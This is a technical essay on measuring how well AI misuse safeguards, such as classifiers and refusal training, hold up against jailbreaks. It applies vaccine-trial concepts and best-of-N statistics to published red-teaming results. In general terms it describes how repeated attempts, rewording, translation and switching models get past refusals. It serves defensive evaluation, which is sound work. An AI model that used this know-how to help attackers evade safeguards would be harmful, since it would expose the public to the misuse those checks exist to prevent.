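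A blocked attempt can still succeed. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and that model may be able to do what the attacker wants.

A stricter definition of exposure would count only attempts that give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic takes this approach in a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak used to find a vulnerability that every scanner already detects scores zero, although it would have scored higher before the vulnerability was public. This is sensible for judging risk, but it makes the set of exposures shrink as other tools improve, so evaluations from different months would not be comparable.

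### Subject matter, language or attack form

Developers usually sort attacks by subject matter, but how much the failure rate varies by subject depends on how people ask. In tests by Maple and colleagues, the rate of unsafe responses to plain prompts ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content, a thirteenfold difference. For jailbreak versions of the prompts, the highest rate was only about one and a half times the lowest.

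Sorting by language may reveal less. In the multilingual tests, every model had its lowest rate of harmful responses in English, but only a DeepSeek model exceeded 10% in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). The differences between languages were not statistically significant for any single model.

The form of the attack made a large difference in the robot experiment. Wang and colleagues applied five forms of attack to 300 unsafe instructions and measured how often the harm occurred with and without each guardrail. The next table shows two of the guardrails, in versions that read only the instruction's text. The efficacies are calculated from the published rates.

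| Attack form | Harm, no guardrail | Harm, EMBGuard | Efficacy | Harm, Llama Guard 3 Vision | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.4% | 16.4% | 49% | 24.8% | 24% |
| 2 | 55.3% | 20.1% | 64% | 21.0% | 62% |
| 3 | 48.1% | 5.7% | 88% | 12.4% | 74% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 21.0% | 61% | 32.7% | 39% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 35.4% | 29% | 9.7% | 80% |
| Average | 47.7% | 19.7% | 59% | 20.1% | 58% |

The two guardrails have nearly the same overall efficacy but different weaknesses. EMBGuard does worst against the fifth form, which Llama Guard 3 Vision handles best. Sorting the same episodes by kind of household harm might have hidden this contrast completely.

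A weakness may also exist only in a combination, such as one attack form in one language. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) allows for this with a statistical model in which the effect of language can vary with the attack strategy and the category of harm. An evaluator could define each type as a combination, but 16 policy areas, seven languages and five attack forms would make 560 types, and most would have no residual failures.

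### Uptake and replacement

Uptake has a clear meaning for a classifier outside the model, because the classifier either ran on a given piece of traffic or didn't. Refusal training is part of the model, so nobody can leave it off for one user by mistake. An evaluator could say that the training had uptake for a goal if the model reliably refuses that goal. But then a goal without uptake is hard to distinguish from a goal outside the safeguard's coverage.

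Edlefsen's model separates uneven coverage from incomplete uptake by giving each subject a single yes-or-no uptake that applies to every targeted type. This works better for a person who could meet several types of virus than for a harmful goal that belongs to only one category. Suppose a model always complies with a fifth of the goals in each category and always refuses the rest. The failures look like incomplete uptake until somebody notices what the successful goals have in common. Then they look like a gap in coverage, though the repair is more training in either case.

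Safeguards that depend on the account raise another problem, because uptake may be related to what the attacker wants. Suppose strict refusal rules apply only to flagged accounts, where they stop every cyberattack and every fraud. There are 500 attackers of each kind, each making one attempt. The system flags 80% of the cyber attackers and none of the fraudsters, so 100 cyber attackers and 500 fraudsters succeed. If an analyst treats cyberattacks as the only targeted type, these invented counts give an uptake of 0.8 and a sieve effect strength of 0.67, and they pass the check on the model. Yet the developer needs to flag the fraudsters, not extend the rules to fraud, which they already cover.

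Whether a second attempt counts as replacement depends on how the evaluator sorts attempts into types. If a blocked attacker translates the request and succeeds, an evaluator who sorts by language would call that a replacement failure. One who sorts by subject matter would call it another exposure to the same type, and so evidence of a leak.

Attackers can also switch to another model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for weapons or cyberattack requests cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they warn that people blocked by one model could look for another. A vaccine trial would count an infection wherever the volunteer caught it, but an evaluation of a single model counts the safeguard as successful when an attacker leaves, even if the attacker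 then gets the same help elsewhere.

### When one label hides two types

Suppose a safeguard, E, is always in force and never leaks. It faces 1,000 attackers, split evenly among four attack categories, who each make one attempt. Each category has two equally common sub-types, and E blocks every attack of the first sub-type and none of the second.

| Labels the analyst uses (invented) | Residual failures | Sieve effect strength, p_s | Uptake, p_t |
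|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories | 125 in each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Eight sub-types | 0 in four, 125 in the other four | 1 | 1 |

With four labels, E appears to cover everything but to be in force for only half of attackers. The developer would search for unguarded traffic and find none. With eight labels, all 500 failures are due to missing coverage. The developer could not detect the mistake from the four-label counts, because they fit all-or-none protection perfectly.

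The general rule is simple if nobody switches and nothing leaks. Let c be the share of a category's would-be failures that belong to covered sub-types. Then

efficacy in the category = p_t × c

An efficacy of 0.5 could mean half uptake and full coverage, full uptake and half coverage, or something between, such as 0.8 × 0.625. But c can't exceed 1, so uptake must be at least as high as the efficacy in the best-protected category. If I_max is that efficacy and I_E the overall efficacy, then

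p_s ≥ (I_max − I_E) / (1 − I_E)

This bound doesn't help with Safeguard E, because every category has the same efficacy and the bound is therefore zero. It does help with EMBGuard, whose best efficacy is 0.88 and overall efficacy is 0.59, so p_s is at least about 0.71. An analyst who assumed that the fifth attack form was untargeted and the other four were fully targeted would have calculated a p_s of 0.19. That assumption would have failed the model check, because the overall efficacy of 0.59 exceeds the permitted maximum of 0.53. EMBGuard reduced harm even from the fifth form, so it must cover that form at least partly.

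The 0.71 depends on uptake being equally common for every attack form and on there being no leaks. If the guardrail always ran but missed some attacks by chance, the number would still be useful as the share of the remaining harm that would disappear if EMBGuard worked as well against every form as it does against the third.

Real safeguards often divide a familiar category in two. Fable 5.1's classifiers block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers, but allow them in source code, where it thinks users are more likely to be defenders. A test that labeled both "vulnerability finding" would show partial protection. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology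 and toxicology. An evaluator who tracked only "biology" could mistake this for a widespread loss of protection.

In both cases the developer left part of the category open on purpose, so an evaluator also has to decide whether a successful attack there counts as a safeguard failure.

Finer labels can mislead as well. At the extreme, an analyst could label every prompt as its own type and, after seeing the results, declare that the safeguard targets exactly the prompts it blocked. No targeted prompt would then appear among the failures, so p_s would be 1 regardless of why the safeguard failed. To prevent this, the analyst has to choose the labels and the list of targeted types before looking at the results.

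### What published category differences measure

There is good evidence that protection is uneven, but the published figures measure several different things. The UK AI Security Institute reports the largest contrast, with about five hours needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful categories. These figures measure the testers' time, which the speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* calls a rough metric, and the safeguards eventually failed in both cases. The five hours could reflect a classifier that rarely misses harmful content or a small gap that is hard to find, and we can't tell which from the time alone.

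Timm and colleagues instead count universal jailbreaks, meaning those that work for more than 75% of the goals in a domain. Among combinations of techniques put together by experts, ten were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number. The developer seems to have improved the safeguard only for biology. But the zero doesn't mean that every attack failed, since a jailbreak that worked for 70% of the goals wouldn't be counted. The comparison also doesn't include a version of either model without safeguards.

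For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has published something that most evaluations lack, which is a list of what the safeguard is supposed to cover. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four grades:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits. The company expects to block these until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
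- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems. The company expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known bugs. Any blocks here are probably false alarms.

Fraud without a cybersecurity element is outside these classifiers' scope. An analyst could use the list to choose the targeted types in advance, but couldn't calculate p_s from it, because it describes intentions and gives no failure rates. The third grade also fits Edlefsen's model poorly, because the model requires each type to be either targeted or not.

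Fable 5.1's system card reports rates, but it shows almost no failures in cybersecurity. The classifiers flagged every harmful example in the developer's coverage test. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, an automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use queries and none of 100 harmful ones.

Failures were more common in long conversations on other subjects, which Anthropic tested with the classifiers off. In the suicide and self-harm tests, the model responded appropriately in 60% of conversations without a system prompt and 94% with one. In the child safety tests, the figures were 84% and 100%. Anthropic warns against comparing scores between categories because each has its own grading rules.

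Efficacy is somewhat safer to compare, because both arms within a category are graded by the same rules. If stricter grading multiplied the failures in both arms by the same factor, the factor would cancel. It would not cancel if the graders also marked down responses that no system prompt could change, and grading errors can distort the result too. The system prompt prevented 85% of the inappropriate responses on suicide and self-harm and all of them on child safety, but the samples are small. The 60% has a margin of 14 percentage points either way, so the difference between 85% and 100% may be due to chance.

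OpenAI ran its category tests for GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model. It built the tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it notes that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The mix of failures therefore partly reflects where the earlier models were weak, and a p_s calculated from that mix would describe the test set more than the model's users.

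Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through was therefore 79% lower for Astra (8.5% versus 41%). But Sol is not a control arm for Astra, because the two models differ in more than one safeguard.

To calculate p_s, an analyst needs failures sorted by type, with and without the safeguard, and a list, made beforehand, of the types it targets. The robot experiment provides the sorted failures but no such list. Anthropic could provide all of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Running the same attacks on both models would provide a control arm for those safeguards. Comparing the two models' customers would not, because organisations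 must apply for access to Mythos and have a beneficial use for it, so its users are unlikely to include the same mix of attackers.

### Reading uptake from the logs

For external classifiers, developers can largely rely on logs of where the safeguard ran instead of estimating uptake from patterns of failure. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity system, for example, starts with a probe that examines the model's internal activity on all traffic, so a complete log would measure uptake directly, without the assumptions the estimate requires. But a log can't help if the fault that disables the safeguard also disables logging, as happened with Anthropic's contractor chats.

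A log can be misread. In Fable 5.1's system, the probe passes only suspicious traffic to a second classifier. If the probe misses an attack, the log will show that the second classifier never ran, which looks like a failure of uptake. But the safeguard as a whole was in force, and the probe was at fault. Searching for unguarded routes into the model would find nothing, but the developer could improve the probe or send more traffic to the second classifier.

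Logs of interventions are less informative than logs of where a safeguard ran. Wang and colleagues report that a guardrail called RoboGuard had a "bypass rate" of 82%, meaning that it never intervened in 82% of attacks, although it was attached to the robot throughout. Harm still fell from 48% of attacks to 24%. Interventions in only 18% of attacks can't fully explain a 24-percentage-point fall, so either RoboGuard also changed the robot's behaviour in ways the bypass rate doesn't capture, or the runs differed for some other reason.

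Trained refusals leave no separate record of uptake. The log shows whether the model refused, which is the outcome the developer is trying to explain. Age-based safeguards record the system's prediction of each user's age, but the developer can't tell from that record which users the system mistook for adults.

Outside evaluators usually see only the model's replies, so they may not know whether a classifier ran, or whether a refusal came from the classifier or the model. They have the most to gain from estimating uptake indirectly. That estimate requires an unguarded version of the model, which they can seldom access, but they can usually send the same request again.

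## Telling a leak from incomplete uptake by repeating attempts

The four invented safeguards, A to D, each let 400 of 1,000 attackers through when each attacker made one attempt. If each attacker instead makes three independent attempts at the same goal, we count the safeguard as having failed against that attacker if any attempt succeeds.

| Safeguard (invented) | Categories covered | In force for | Chance of blocking a covered attempt | Failures after 1 attempt | After 2 | After 3 |
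|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 80% | 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 60% | 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.6 | 400 | 640 | 784 |
| D | 3 of 4 | 100% | 0.8 | 400 | 520 | 616 |

A and B stop the same attackers however often they try. C stops all three attempts with probability 0.6^3, or 0.216, so 784 of the 1,000 attackers get through. D stops all three attempts in a covered category with probability 0.8^3, or 0.512, so 366 of the 750 attackers there get through. The 250 in the uncovered category succeed as before, which brings D's total to 616.

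One attempt can't separate A from D because it reveals only the product of the uptake, p_t, and the chance e that the safeguard blocks a covered attempt where it is in force. If attackers in a covered category make k attempts each,

share of attackers stopped = p_t × e^k

Each extra attempt multiplies this share by e and doesn't change p_t. So e is the share stopped after two attempts divided by the share stopped after one, and p_t is the share stopped after one attempt divided by e. For A, the shares are 80% and 80%, so e is 1 and p_t is 0.8. For D, they are 80% and 64%, so e is 0.8 and p_t is 1. A safeguard with 90% uptake that blocks 89% of covered attempts would stop 80% and then 71%, and the same two divisions recover its uptake and blocking rate.

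Edlefsen's estimators, which assume no leaks, put D's uptake at 0.80 after one attempt, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three. Real uptake wouldn't fall just because attackers tried again, so this decline suggests a leak.

Evaluators can learn more if attackers keep trying after they succeed. The next table shows what would happen to the 250 attackers in one covered category.

| Successes in three attempts (invented) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
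|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| D | 128 | 96 | 24 | 2 |

Under A, the 50 attackers who meet no safeguard succeed every time. Under D, only two attackers succeed every time, and 120 have mixed results, which A can't produce. The two-strain experiment on trout relied on the same reasoning.

These figures assume that every attempt would succeed without the safeguard. If only half of attempts would, B would let through 200 attackers after one attempt and 350 after three, which looks like a leak. But successes in the control arm would also rise, from 500 to 875, so B's efficacy would stay at 60%, while C's would fall from 60% to 44%. The evaluator therefore needs to repeat the attempts in both arms and look for a fall in efficacy.

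Even then, efficacy can fall for reasons other than a weak filter. Suppose a fifth of a company's servers run without the safeguard. If each account always reaches the same server, the failures follow A's pattern. If each request goes to a random server, an attacker who fails once has a one-in-five chance on the next try. The failures then follow D's pattern even though the filter never misses, and the fix is still to deploy the safeguard on more servers.

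### The same refusal training at different temperatures

If the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, a language model should give the same reply to the same prompt every time. Each prompt would then either always succeed or always fail, and any safeguard would look all-or-none to an evaluator who only repeated identical prompts.

Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of the 100 harmful prompts at each temperature. For the larger of their two Llama 2 chat models, the average chance of success on one attempt stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. Yet the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. The average stayed steady because the chance of success fell for many prompts, which offset small gains for others.

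The average can hide such a change. In an invented example, 20 of 100 prompts always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the 20 succeed 80% of the time and the 80 succeed 5% of the time. The average success rate is 20% in both cases, but the number of prompts that succeed at least once in 49 attempts rises from 20 to about 94.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't use vaccine terms, but their result can be interpreted as a move from nearly all-or-none protection towards leaky protection with the same average efficacy. This interpretation treats each prompt as a subject and assumes that the model would always comply without refusal training. It fits their smaller model less well, because that model's one-attempt success rate rose more clearly with temperature, which means its average protection also weakened. The training is the same at every temperature,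 so whether its protection is leaky depends partly on a setting that the developer or user can change.

The effect can be large even without a jailbreak. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts to the smaller model 50 times each at a temperature of 2, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study, with a different judge, reported 31% on a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some of these prompts weren't really harmful, so the rise is more informative than either percentage.

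In a newer experiment at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*) sent 50 harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model, unchanged, 100 times each. An AI judge scored how specific and convincing each answer was. By its scores, none of the requests had succeeded on a single attempt, but half succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, although a judge's occasional mistakes also add up over that many replies. In an informal manual review, the share was about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that refusal training makes harmful answers less likely instead of ruling them out.

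The figure of one half doesn't show how widespread the leak is. All 50 requests might have a 0.7% chance of success on each attempt, or 25 might have a 5% chance and the other 25 none. In both cases, about 25 requests would have succeeded after 100 attempts each, and there could easily be no successes on the first attempt. After 200 attempts each, about 38 requests would have succeeded in the first case and still only 25 in the second. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of successes against attempts, which would distinguish the two cases.

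### A beta distribution of success rates

The two divisions that recover e and p_t also require the safeguard to be equally strong for everyone it protects. Suppose the chance of blocking an attempt varies evenly between 0 and 1 from person to person. The safeguard then stops 50% of attackers who try once and 33% of those who try twice, so the divisions give an uptake of 75% and a blocking chance of 67%, even though the safeguard is in force for everyone. A third attempt can reveal the error, because these estimates imply that the safeguard will stop 22% of attackers who try three times, when it actually stops 25%.

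Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle such variation with a beta distribution. Each goal has its own chance of success per attempt, θ (theta), and the distribution of θ across goals has two parameters, α and β. The average of θ is α/(α + β). If an evaluator makes n attempts at a goal, the probability of y successes is

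P(y) = C(n, y) × B(y + α, n − y + β) / B(α, β)

Here C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose which y attempts succeed, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the beta-binomial model. Multiplying P(y) across all the goals gives the likelihood of the data, and the analyst picks the α and β that maximize it.

All-or-none and leaky protection are the two limits of this model. For a fixed average m, the variance of θ is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1). As α + β approaches zero, every goal approaches certain success or certain failure, which is all-or-none protection. As α + β grows, every goal approaches the same chance of success, which is leaky protection. White and colleagues order vaccines the same way, but their distribution describes the chance of blocking an exposure, so α and β swap roles. The next table gives failures among 1,000 attackers, with B and C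 as the two extremes.

| Safeguard (invented) | α | β | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (all-or-none) | – | – | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Strongly U-shaped | 0.04 | 0.06 | 400 | 433 | 510 |
| Mildly U-shaped | 0.4 | 0.6 | 400 | 584 | 894 |
| Single hump | 4 | 6 | 400 | 745 | 1,000 |
| C (leaky) | – | – | 400 | 784 | 1,000 |

To predict success in many attempts, Feng and colleagues average (1 − θ)^N, the chance that N attempts at a goal all fail, over the fitted distribution. For large N this gives

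share of goals that succeed ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The important part is N^(−α). Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of goals that still haven't succeeded by 10^(−α). In the version that worked best, the analyst takes that share directly from the data at n attempts and multiplies it by (n/N)^α.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with twelve combinations of attack method, model and judge. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true success rates, then used samples of 100 to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate.

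The simple method fails because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. It also predicts that a request with even one success in 100 is almost certain to succeed within 1,000. Its predicted success rate for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the share of requests that had already succeeded by 100.

The next table shows three of the twelve combinations, involving OpenAI's older GPT-4.1-mini and a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first three percentage columns are calculated from the published α and β, and the last gives the values Feng and colleagues measured.

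| Model and attack method | α | β | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1,000 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, method 1 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 65% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, method 2 | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 77% | 90% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, method 2 | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 82% | 97% | 98% |

The models' ranking reverses between the first attempt and the thousandth. GPT-4.1-mini looks weakest against method 1 on one attempt, but many of the requests that fail once with that method keep failing. Its distribution is U-shaped, which makes its protection the closest of the three to all-or-none. Llama 3.1 8B resists 95% of first attempts, but almost every request succeeds if it is repeated enough times. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow quickly with more attempts, but their formula implies the opposite.

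### How varied goals produce a power law

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability θ, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − θ)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But when researchers average over many goals, the share not yet achieved often shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

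Suppose 1,000 goals each have a 50% chance of success per attempt. After nine attempts, about two would remain unachieved, and after 99, none. If their chances were instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with the same 50% average, about 100 goals would remain after nine attempts, ten after 99, and one after 999. The easy goals succeed early, so after k attempts the curve depends mainly on goals whose chance of success is roughly 1/k or less. When k is ten times larger, there are a tenth as many of these goals.

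Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of goals near θ = 0 is proportional to θ^(b−1), the share remaining after k attempts shrinks as k^(−b) for large k. Under mild conditions, a power law in the total also implies that shape near zero. A beta distribution has this shape with b = α, which gives the N^(−α). Gomes and colleagues describe the vaccine counterpart, in which varied susceptibility flattens the curve of infection against dose.

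The explanation was tested on 159 harmful prompts, each sent repeatedly to several models. For each prompt, the chance that it had still not succeeded fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the combined figure for all prompts followed a power law for most models. For Llama 3 8B, the combined figure fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded against that model within the attempts allowed, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the decline.

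A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence of all-or-none protection. A safeguard that leaks on every goal, but at very different rates, could also produce one.

The power law may be only approximate. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 prompts on small open models and found that the exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. He proposes a distribution with fewer extremely hard goals than the beta. Fitted to at most 100 variants of each prompt, his distribution predicted the share of prompts remaining at larger numbers of variants to within a factor of about 1.2 on two models, while the beta was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. Feng and colleagues also note that their method underestimates successes more often than it overestimates them, as it would if the beta had too many very hard goals.

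Forecasts of this kind are useful only for predicting results over more attempts than an evaluator has made. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) combine up to four beta distributions and greatly reduce errors when predicting results over 60 attempts from five attempts on mathematics and science questions. They recommend counting directly once an evaluator has made as many attempts as the forecast would cover.

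### Goals that never succeed

Under a beta distribution, no goal has exactly zero chance of success, so every goal should succeed with enough attempts. In the earlier table, the strongly U-shaped safeguard has 433 failures after three attempts and 510 after 100, and it would have about 660 after a million. Safeguard B would still have 400, because nothing gets past it where it is in force.

Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π (pi) of goals that can never succeed, with the success probabilities of the rest following a beta distribution. The overall success rate then levels off at 1 − π instead of 100%. They mention that a similar addition could represent goals that always succeed. Such additions may be needed, because the plain beta clearly fitted only nine of their twelve combinations. They attribute the problems in the other three partly to too many requests with success probabilities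 near 0 or 1.

In principle, the extended model could add leaks to Edlefsen's division. Within a covered category, attackers who always succeed would represent incomplete uptake, those who never succeed complete protection, and the beta part leaks. However, it is hard to tell a zero chance of success from a very small one.

If 100 attempts at a goal all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 failed attempts, it could still be as high as about 0.03%. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same problem in their own data. They could count the prompts with success rates below one divided by the number of samples, but they could not tell those rates apart.

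Suppose 200 of 1,000 goals haven't been achieved after 100 attempts each. They might be impossible, or each attempt might have a one in 1,000 chance of success. In the second case, another 1,000 attempts at each goal would achieve about 126 of them. The first 100 attempts can't distinguish the two cases, so a fitted value of π would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the beta distribution near zero.

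Dropping these goals from the analysis would be worse. When Biroli used stricter judges, up to 43 of his 400 prompts never succeeded. He kept such prompts in the fit as censored observations, much as a vaccine trial keeps people who are still uninfected when it ends. Leaving the prompts out made the models look easier to break than they were.

An evaluator therefore can't prove that a safeguard never leaks, but can put an upper limit on a given attacker's chance of success. If each attempt at a covered goal has at most a 0.03% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has at most about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. With 10,000 attempts, that limit rises to about 95%.

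### New wordings and attackers who learn

All these calculations assume that each retry is a fresh attempt with the same chance of success. Changing the wording can break that assumption. Suppose a filter always blocks 80% of wordings and never blocks the other 20%, and 1,000 attackers each choose a wording at random. If they repeat the same wording, 200 succeed, however many times they try, and the filter looks all-or-none. If they pick a new wording at random each time, 488 succeed within three attempts, and the same filter looks leaky. The filter actually has a gap in its coverage, which neither test alone would reveal.

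Biroli's experiments suggest that this is realistic. He took many small random variants of each prompt and drew up to 300 replies to each variant, so he could separate differences between variants from chance differences between replies to the same variant. On one model, its internal activity, measured before it began to answer, explained 69% of the variation in log success rate between variants of the same prompt. A new variant is therefore partly a new exposure, with its own chance of success. An evaluator who wants to detect leaks should repeat the exact wording first and test new wordings separately.

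Attackers who learn from refusals cause a different problem, because their chance of success changes between attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also use a beta-binomial model in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They exclude methods that adapt to earlier results because they assume that each goal's chance of success stays fixed. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of success on the first attempt and, having learned from the refusal, a 30% chance on the second. The safeguard stops 80% of them on the first attempt and 56% on both. Dividing 56% by 80% gives a blocking chance of 70%, and dividing 80% by 70% gives an uptake of 114%, which is impossible. With weaker uptake, the same learning could give a believable but wrong answer.

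The safeguard may also react to earlier attempts. A retry in the same conversation isn't independent, because the earlier refusal is in the model's context. Or suppose the developer suspends an account as soon as Safeguard D blocks a request from it. If attackers have only one account each, nobody D stops can try again, so its failures stay at 400 and its results look exactly like A's. For these attackers, the protection really has become all-or-none. Attackers with three accounts could still make three attempts.

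## Designing an AI evaluation that can support the division

An evaluator can use repeated attempts to distinguish leaks from incomplete uptake, but only if the attempts are planned in advance. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a faulty comparison of attack success rates afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail. The procedure below is a proposal, and numbers without a named source are invented.

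### The procedure

The evaluator begins by writing down the goals, the categories, which categories the safeguard targets, what counts as success, and how many attempts each attacker gets. Any changes to these choices belong in a pilot. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) amended its protocol several times during a pilot and labelled those results as pilot results. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) kept to its fixed protocol and reported one study as incomplete, because the chosen model became unavailable before data collection and the protocol forbade a substitute.

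The evaluator must also test every goal without the safeguard. In the pilot for *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, only 7 of 14 attack runs had any effect when no defence was present, and in three of the seven scenarios none did. Goals that fail without a defence can't show protection, but the evaluator should use a separate pilot run to choose which to drop. Suppose every goal succeeds on half of unguarded attempts and the safeguard does nothing. If the evaluator kept only the goals that succeeded in the control arm, that arm's success rate would become 100% while the guarded arm's stayed at 50%, and the safeguard would appear to have an efficacy of 50%.

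The next step is to randomise whether the safeguard is in force. A developer can assign attackers at random to three arms. In one the safeguard is off. In another it is on for every attempt, and the developer confirms this from the logs. The last arm sends attackers through the routes that real users take, in realistic proportions, so that any gaps in deployment show up. If the goals are fixed prompts that software can replay, each goal can go through all three. Here are the failures by category for Safeguard A, which covers three categories for 80% of attackers, and Safeguard D, which is always on but misses a fifth of covered attempts:

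| Arm (invented, 1,000 attackers each) | Safeguard A | Safeguard D |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 250, 250, 250, 250 |
| On for everyone | 0, 0, 0, 250 | 50, 50, 50, 250 |
| As deployed | 50, 50, 50, 250 | 50, 50, 50, 250 |

The middle row can be used to distinguish A from D after a single attempt. Outside evaluators usually can't force a safeguard to turn on, so they have to rely on retries.

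During the test, the evaluator logs each attempt's wording, time, attacker and category, the safeguard's version, whether each layer ran and acted, and the outcome. Outcomes alone can hide how often a control blocked a violation. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent attempted violations at a rate of 82%, but only 41% took effect because external controls blocked the rest.

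Evaluators who log only final refusals can also credit the wrong layer. Mahato tested safeguards placed after commercial models, measuring how much more often the whole system intervened on risky biology questions than on matched benign ones. Two of the six model-safeguard combinations passed the test. In both, the model provider's own refusals accounted for a difference of 55.3 percentage points, while the added safeguards contributed −4.3 points in one and nothing in the other.

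Attackers then repeat each attempt in a fresh conversation, using exactly the same wording, in every arm before they try new wordings. Evaluators should also randomly divide the attackers into those who may switch category when blocked and those who may not. If the two groups are the same size, the replacement rate is the number of extra failures in the group that may switch, divided by the number of attackers stopped in the other group. Evaluators then don't have to infer the rate from the mix of failures.

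*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) has a hypothetical red team (people paid to break the safeguards) choose the easiest requests first. This gives a cautious estimate of risk, but the mix of failures then depends on which requests the red team chose. The paper also suggests assigning requests in random order, which would suit the attackers who are not allowed to switch.

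Finally, the evaluator estimates efficacy, uptake, replacement, sieve effect strength (p_s) and the number of failures that need each repair, with an interval for each estimate. The intervals can come from a bootstrap, which redraws the sample thousands of times and recalculates every estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, redrew whole papers because comparisons within a paper are related, and redrew its AI judge's error rates at the same time. A safeguard evaluator could redraw whole attackers in the same way.

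### Comparable quantities and valid measurements

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities would be worth comparing even if the evaluator knew them exactly. Each quantity depends on the standard of success, the population of goals and the conditions of attack, and all three must match between arms.

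An evaluator can easily overlook adaptation by developing attacks on the unguarded model and replaying them on the guarded one. This tests how the safeguard handles attackers who don't know about it. Attackers who adapt to it would probably succeed more often, and perhaps in different categories. It is useful to measure both groups, but p_s can differ between them.

The evaluation's design also depends on which population of goals p_s is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A developer repairing known failures needs p_s for the goals in the test, but to make a claim about future attackers, they need p_s for the wider population,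 which is more uncertain.

The second requirement is measurement validity, meaning that the measured rates reflect the quantities they are supposed to estimate. Including harmless goals in the test violates this requirement, because a good safeguard lets harmless prompts through and the evaluation counts them as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another team had classed as forbidden political activity. They found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one prompt, would clearly not break it for two, and was borderline for the other seven. If a fifth of the goals in each covered category were harmless, a perfect safeguard would appear to have an uptake of only 0.8.

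### When the judge makes mistakes

Most evaluations use an AI judge to decide which attacks succeeded. Let a be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

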